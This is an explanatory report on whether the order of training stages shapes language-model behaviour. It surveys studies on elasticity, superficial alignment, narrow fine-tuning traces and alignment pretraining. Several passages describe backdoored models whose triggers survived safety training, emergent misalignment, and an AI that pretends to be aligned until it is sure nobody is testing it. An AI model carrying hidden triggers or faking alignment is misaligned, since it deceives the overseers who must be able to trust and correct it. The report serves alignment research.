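Given a fixed set of 50 formal and 50 casual replies, the same learner would finish with equal tallies whatever order they came in. Without a fixed set, it learns the same way, but early chance events affect which examples it receives later. Because the two styles earn equal rewards, the optimum under a KL penalty keeps their original proportions, so the penalty would pull both learners back towards an even split. This can limit this kind of path dependence, although a weak penalty may not do so before training ends.

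### What survives of the claim about order

A supervised fine-tuning stage is a set of examples that exist before training, so a developer can shuffle them into any other stage that uses next-token prediction. Researchers can therefore compare the shuffled and original orders to test whether it matters that a particular dataset comes late in training.

In preference training on fixed pairs, the pairs can be moved to another point in training, but someone must choose a reference model for the new position. Moving them much earlier could also make them useless, because the method depends on earlier training to make good replies likely. A model can satisfy a pair by making the preferred reply a thousand times as probable as the rejected one while almost never writing either. The order of two sets of preferences can still matter in practice, as in the experiments on harmlessness and helpfulness.

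If online RLHF were moved to a different point in training, only the prompts, the reward model and the training rule would stay the same. Mixing in RLHF updates from the start, as nostalgebraist suggested, would reward a different series of replies, because the model would be incoherent at first. The alternative is therefore not "the same data in another order". RLHF's late position matters partly because it allows sampling from a capable model, which is a different advantage from being the last stage to update the weights.

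Neither *RL's Razor* nor Chen and colleagues ran two online reward stages in both orders, which would be needed to test whether it also matters which stage comes last. Their results suggest that a later reward stage often leaves earlier behaviour intact, so the order effect might be small. But both based their rewards on automatic checks of correctness, and a reward model trained on human preferences could push a chatbot much further from where it started.

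## Whether fine-tuned behaviour is robust or superficial

If a chatbot behaves well only because its assistant data came last, the next dataset might undo that behaviour. Suspicions like this lead people to call alignment training superficial. "Superficial" has at least three meanings here, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

### Three meanings of "superficial"

A fine-tuned behaviour is fragile if a little later training removes it, slight if it took only a small change to the base model, and confined if it appears only for inputs that resemble the fine-tuning data.

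A model with two weights is enough to show how these meanings differ. Its output is w + u for inputs that contain a cue and w for inputs that don't. In the base model, both weights are 0. Fine-tuning changes one of them, and later training uses only inputs without the cue, with a target output of 0.

| What fine-tuning does | Slight | Confined to the cue | Fragile under the later training |
|---|---|---|---|
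| Raises u by 0.1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Raises u by 10 | No | Yes | No |
| Raises w by 0.1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Raises w by 10 | No | No | Yes |

The later training can't change u, because u has no effect on inputs without the cue, but it does change w. With squared error and a fixed learning rate, each step removes the same fraction of the remaining change, so a change of 10 halves as quickly as a change of 0.1. The size of a change therefore doesn't predict here how long it will last. If the later data contained the cue with a target of 0, all four behaviours would be fragile.

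Ordinary fine-tuning on inputs with the cue changes both weights. With a target of 1, w and u each rise to 0.5, and the behaviour partly spreads to inputs without the cue. Later training without the cue returns w to 0, which removes the behaviour from those inputs and reduces the output for inputs with the cue from 1 to 0.5.

Real models show similar combinations. The backdoors in Anthropic's largest models were confined by design to prompts containing a trigger, yet safety training failed to remove them. The disclaimers in Maczan's test of chat models were not confined to the chat template, though they may have been superficial in other ways.

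### The dilemma

Alignment training follows pretraining, and somebody may train the finished chatbot further. If later data always override earlier data, alignment training can replace bad habits from pretraining, but further training can replace the alignment too. If later data never override earlier data, alignment lasts, but so do the bad habits it was supposed to remove.

A developer can avoid this problem only if the two transitions differ in a way that favours alignment. They may differ in how much the new data conflict with the model's existing behaviour. Alignment data often contradict what a base model would write in reply to a user, whereas later training on chemistry or Python seldom contradicts the chatbot's good behaviour. Alignment could therefore override the base model's behaviour and still persist through later training.

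This helps, but even compatible data can cause forgetting when they change shared weights, as happened in several of the experiments above. It also offers no protection when the later data conflict with the earlier data, and researchers have repeatedly found that brief further training can weaken a model's safety behaviour.

Appealing to the amount of data is less promising. Pretraining uses far more data than post-training, so if the larger dataset always determined behaviour, alignment training would fail, and chatbots would still continue a user's question with more questions. The effects of a large alignment dataset might still be harder to override with a small later dataset.

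A cue can protect a behaviour very well, whether the behaviour is good or bad. The chat format may protect the assistant's habits from later training on plain text, just as the cue protects u. The year in the prompt likewise protected Anthropic's backdoor from safety training. A developer who knew the cue could include it in the alignment data, but a developer whose model had been tampered with would not know it.

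Alignment training can both take hold and last, but whether it does depends on the data before and after it.

### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that the amount of data matters a great deal and that this favours pretraining. They compare a language model to a spring and describe two parts of its elasticity. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution of outputs. Rebound is an aligned model's tendency to return towards that distribution when someone trains it in the opposite direction, and to return faster the more thoroughly it was aligned.

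Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A model that gives the correct next token a high probability needs few bits to encode it, so a lower loss means better compression. They consider a large dataset D₁, which stands for pretraining, a smaller one D₂, which stands for alignment, and a much smaller D₃, which disturbs the model. As D₃ grows, compression of D₂ changes faster than compression of D₁, by a factor that grows in proportion to

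k = |D₁| / |D₂|

where the bars mean the size of a dataset. For Olmo 3, k would be roughly 130. The comparison is with two springs joined end to end: the same force stretches the stiff one less, and the size of the dataset has the role of stiffness.

The theorem can't explain an effect of order, because order doesn't appear in it. It describes a model that compresses all three datasets together, which is closer to training on shuffled data than to training in stages. It also assumes that probability is distributed among possible responses in a particular way, which Ji and colleagues name as the theory's main limitation. The evidence for elasticity in real chatbots therefore comes from their experiments.

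To test resistance, the researchers fine-tuned three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights and saved a copy of each at three successive points. Every copy answered the same held-out prompts. The researchers then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers, and later copies on earlier copies' answers. Training later copies on earlier copies' answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, by as little as 0.0002 and as much as 0.096. The two directions use different text, so some of the gap may exist because the earlier copies' answers were easier to predict.

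In a test of rebound, two models were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The models trained on more positive reviews wrote more positively at first, but they lost this tendency faster and ended up writing less positively than the others. The decline was steep at first and then slowed. An experiment with safe and unsafe answers produced the same pattern.

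A faster fall can happen without anything like a spring. Suppose one model starts with a score of 1, another starts with 0.6, and each training step removes a tenth of what remains. The first model loses 0.1 in the first step and the second loses only 0.06, but after ten steps the first is still ahead, at 0.35 compared with 0.21. The reversal in Ji and colleagues' experiment is harder to explain, because simple learning of this kind would never put the more thoroughly trained model behind.

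Across models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, rebound was stronger in the larger ones. It was also stronger after longer pretraining, across a range of 2 to 3 trillion tokens. This seems to conflict with the evidence that larger models forget less. However, the later data in these experiments directly opposed the earlier data, so larger models may have rebounded more because they learned the negative reviews faster. A better test would use later data that are neutral towards the fine-tuned behaviour, because a model should then drift back only if it has a real tendency to return to its pretrained state.

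### Training a chatbot back towards its base

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, followed fine-tuning with data that resembled pretraining, rather than data that opposed the fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights on ten passes through a set of instructions, saving copies along the way. They then "restored" each copy with a single pass through about 40,000 passages of web text, as much text as one pass through the instructions. They chose passages that a Llama model already predicted well, so that the text would revive the style of pretraining without teaching the model much.

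Instruction tuning had made the models steadily worse at predicting web text. After restoration, the copies predicted it about as well as the base model, however much worse they had become. On two tests of knowledge and reasoning, copies from the early passes recovered to the base model's level or slightly above it, while copies from the late passes improved but stayed clearly below it. Zhang and colleagues call the late losses actual forgetting and the early ones pseudo forgetting, because the early passes changed the kind of text the model predicted but did not remove its knowledge.

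A modest amount of web text could therefore reverse one effect of instruction tuning. The experiment doesn't show that the web text also removed the assistant's behaviour. A model might predict web pages as well as its base model does and still answer questions whenever a prompt uses the chat format. The additional web text could also explain some of the small improvement over the base model.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

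The idea that fine-tuning changes a model's style but not its knowledge became well known in 2023. Researchers at Meta and elsewhere fine-tuned a large Llama model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, and the resulting model, LIMA, answered a wide range of questions well. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model acquires its abilities almost entirely in pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style or format to use.

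In this report's terms, this claim means that fine-tuning is slight. It doesn't directly imply anything about how long the style will last or which inputs will produce it. Success with a small dataset doesn't prove that the change was small, since developers can repeat 1,000 examples many times and choose the step size. The Olmo 3 team used far more data, presumably because they expected the extra data to help.

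Zhang and colleagues' results for the early passes fit the hypothesis fairly well, although the models kept changing how they distributed probability among the answers after learning the required format. The researchers interpret this change as the models connecting what they know to the new format. The late passes are a clearer exception because the models lost knowledge, which would not have happened if fine-tuning had affected only style.

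Studies of models' internals provide further support. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) cites research in which fine-tuned models' weights remained remarkably close to those of their pretrained versions, and fine-tuning mainly adjusted existing abilities. But a small change in weights can change behaviour a lot. If the sign of a weight decides whether a model refuses a request, moving that weight from −0.01 to 0.01 reverses the decision.

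### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

In their own experiments, Minder and colleagues studied narrow fine-tuning, which uses data on a single subject. Researchers often use it to give a model an unusual behaviour they want to study. The team examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, made from seven chat models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Some had learned false facts, such as invented rules for baking cakes. Others gave bad advice, preferred cats or kept a secret word in a guessing game.

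For each one, the team ran 10,000 passages of unrelated web text through the model before and after its narrow fine-tuning. They then compared the activations in the middle layer. If h is the activation at the j-th token of a passage, the average difference is

δⱼ = average of (h after fine-tuning − h before fine-tuning)

over all the passages. They calculated this for the first five tokens only, and interpreted it in two ways. One was to find the words that the difference most resembled, and for the cake model these included "culinary". The other was to add a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model was writing. When they did this, a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist led the cake model to write about baking.

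To measure how much these activation differences revealed, the team asked another language model to use them to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. With the differences and up to five test prompts, it identified at least the broad purpose for 91% of the models. Without the differences, it did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

A single direction in the activations therefore held a good deal of information about what the model had learned. This trace appeared even at the beginning of web pages that had nothing to do with cakes, and it resembles the change to w in the two-weight model. Every training document was about the same subject, so a model could lower its loss by favouring that subject on every input, and the fine-tuning set contained no other data to correct this.

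The team tested this explanation by resetting the activations along that direction to their values in the original model. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models. In two of them it also lowered the loss on ordinary web text, which suggests that the constant bias towards one subject had been a form of overfitting.

Adding unrelated text supplied the missing correction. The team kept the number of fine-tuning documents at 40,000 and mixed in up to 80,000 web passages. As few as 4,000 passages weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of both, the investigating model no longer averaged above the grade for identifying the broad subject on any of the fine-tuned models. However, some models accepted the planted facts less firmly, especially a Llama model with a billion weights. The results show that mixing the same lesson with other text can change how widely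 its effects spread, but they aren't a pure comparison of orders, since the mixed runs had more data in total.

Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind. When the team compared narrowly fine-tuned chat models with the base models from before chat training, the narrow subject was still about as easy to identify. This may not be because the narrow data came last, since they were also far more uniform than the chat data. Minder and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be poor stand-ins for what models learn in ordinary training, which is also a reason for caution about backdoor experiments.

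### Showing a model its post-training data earlier

Mixing can also make a behaviour more durable. Suppose the two-weight model is trained on a mix of inputs with the cue, whose target is 1, and inputs without it, whose target is 0. Training ends at w = 0 and u = 1, so the output for inputs with the cue is 1, just as it was after training on those inputs alone. The two models therefore perform equally well on the fine-tuned task until they are trained further without the cue. That training halves the output for inputs with the cue in the model that had seen only those inputs, but doesn't change the model trained on the mix.

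Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, found a similar pattern in language models with 135 million and 1 billion weights. They pretrained each model on web text (about 10 billion tokens for the smaller one), then post-trained it on a target subject or skill, such as music or following instructions. Finally, they fine-tuned it on something else, such as chemistry, which made it forget some of the target. They varied λ, the fraction of the post-training data also mixed into pretraining.

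In one experiment, models were post-trained on text about music until their loss on held-out music text stopped improving. At that point, the value of λ made almost no difference to the loss. After fine-tuning on chemistry, however, the models with a higher λ predicted music text better, so comparing the models straight after post-training would not have shown which would retain more. But a higher λ also meant up to one extra pass through the music dataset, so this experiment can't separate the effect of seeing the data early from the effect of seeing it more often.

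Their next experiment controlled for this. Every model saw the music data once, with a fraction λ in pretraining and the rest in post-training. Moving more of the data into pretraining raised the loss on music immediately after post-training, but lowered it after fine-tuning on chemistry. This is an order effect, although the two stages probably also differed in learning rate. Feng and colleagues conclude that the best allocation lies between the extremes, yet they also say that retention improved consistently as λ increased. Their results clearly support some early exposure over none, but it is less clear how much is best.

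Early exposure also improved the trade-offs between old and new abilities in all four tested combinations of target and later task, over a range of training settings. The larger model showed a similar improvement. Adding dropout to post-training, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, gave further gains. Replaying a little web text during post-training also helped, though at a billion weights it did less for retention of the target.

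Their explanation uses a simplified network in which the strength of each feature is the product of two weights, a and b. Suppose the target task needs a feature of strength 1, so that the loss is ½(ab − 1)². The gradient is (ab − 1)b for a and (ab − 1)a for b. If both weights are zero, both gradients are zero, so training will never create the feature.

If pretraining includes no target data, the features that only the target task needs stay at zero. Post-training then has to alter features that other tasks share, and later fine-tuning overwrites them. Including target data in pretraining starts to build the specialised features. If the target data make up a fraction α of the pretraining mix and a feature has strength β in the target task, its effective strength in pretraining is αβ, so a small α can be enough if β is large. Post-training can then build on the specialised features, and later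 fine-tuning doesn't change them if its data don't use them.

Weights in a real network are rarely exactly zero, so a missing feature would more likely be slow to learn than impossible to learn. The experiments also measured retention by how well the models predicted held-out text. They did not test whether a model still refused dangerous requests, or whether the results extend to later training on preferences or with reinforcement learning.

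### Pretraining on text about well-behaved AI

Researchers have also tried to instil good behaviour before post-training begins. Korbak and others (2023) built human preferences into pretraining by labelling good and bad text throughout, and reported promising results for simple behaviours in small models. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model learns how an AI assistant should behave from pretraining text about AI.

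They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights. They trained each on 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and 50 billion tokens in midtraining. For one model, they removed most of the text about AI. For two others, they added invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly. These documents made up about 1% of the text.

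The researchers then described more than 4,000 situations to the models and asked which of two choices an AI assistant would make in each. In one situation, the assistant is designing its successor and has to decide whether the new system will serve its developers' goals or the assistant's own. The table gives the percentage of bad choices before any post-training. The invented documents described situations like those in the first group of questions, but not those in the second.

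| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The early data still made a difference after all four models had the same post-training, which closely followed Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made bad choices 9% of the time on the first group of questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text.

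However, after post-training, the model trained on extra text about badly behaved AI made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary web text. If post-training only covered up tendencies from pretraining, this model should have remained the worst. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may have targeted bad behaviour more easily because the model was already familiar with it. Their post-training data mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than the deception and power-seeking that their questions tested. More relevant data might have narrowed the gap between the models.

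The team also varied when the invented documents appeared. Some models were trained on them only in midtraining, and others only in a short extra stage at the end of midtraining. For base models, later placement had the larger effect, even though the models trained on the documents throughout had received about ten times as many of them. One would expect this if recent data have more influence.

After post-training, the models' ranking changed slightly: those that had seen documents about well-behaved AI throughout made bad choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for those that saw them only in the final stage. The larger amount of data could easily explain this small advantage, and pretraining was too expensive for the researchers to repeat each run with other random seeds. The results therefore provide little evidence that starting early is better in itself. However, Feng and colleagues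 cite work by Sam and others in which safety measures in pretraining had more effect the earlier they began, so timing remains an open question.

Tice and colleagues also trained the finished chatbots on about 730 million further tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, which is close to a neutral test of elasticity. The models did not drift back towards their pretraining tendencies, and their rates of bad choices stayed near their post-training levels. An early draft had reported such a drift in two of the models, but the team abandoned that finding after a larger test with a slightly different mixture. The test was gentle because the models had already seen the multiple-choice questions in earlier stages.

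The outcome differed when the later data conflicted with good behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful advice about one subject can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects (emergent misalignment). All four models were susceptible to this, and none of the changes to pretraining consistently reduced it. The effect of the documents about well-behaved AI lasted through neutral training but did not protect the models from opposing data, as expected from the conflict escape from the dilemma.

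Readers online raised objections that these measurements don't settle. One worried that a strong presumption of good behaviour might make failures harder to notice. At present, a model that learns one bad habit may begin to misbehave conspicuously in general, which alerts its developers. A model with a firmer idea of itself as a good assistant might keep the bad habit but otherwise appear fine. This did not happen in the experiments on emergent misalignment, where even the model trained on text about well-behaved AI misbehaved broadly, but larger models could differ.

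Another reader questioned whether such documents could teach trustworthiness. A story in which an AI behaves well fits both an AI with good aims and one that is only pretending until it can safely act on other aims. If the text is equally probable under both hypotheses, Bayesian inference leaves their odds unchanged. A hypothesis that starts three times as likely as the other stays three times as likely, however many stories the model reads. The reader acknowledged that this argument applies only as far as training resembles Bayesian inference.

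In reply, a third participant proposed documents in which an AI has many opportunities to misbehave over a long period and takes none of them. Suppose a pretender had a 10% chance of taking each opportunity. It would pass up ten in a row only about 35% of the time, so a story with ten opportunities would cut the relative odds of pretence to about a third. But a more careful pretender, one that misbehaved only when it was sure nobody was testing it, might pass up all ten, and the story would be no evidence against pretence of that kind. Tice and colleagues' two-choice questions have the same limitation, because a careful pretender would also choose the good action.
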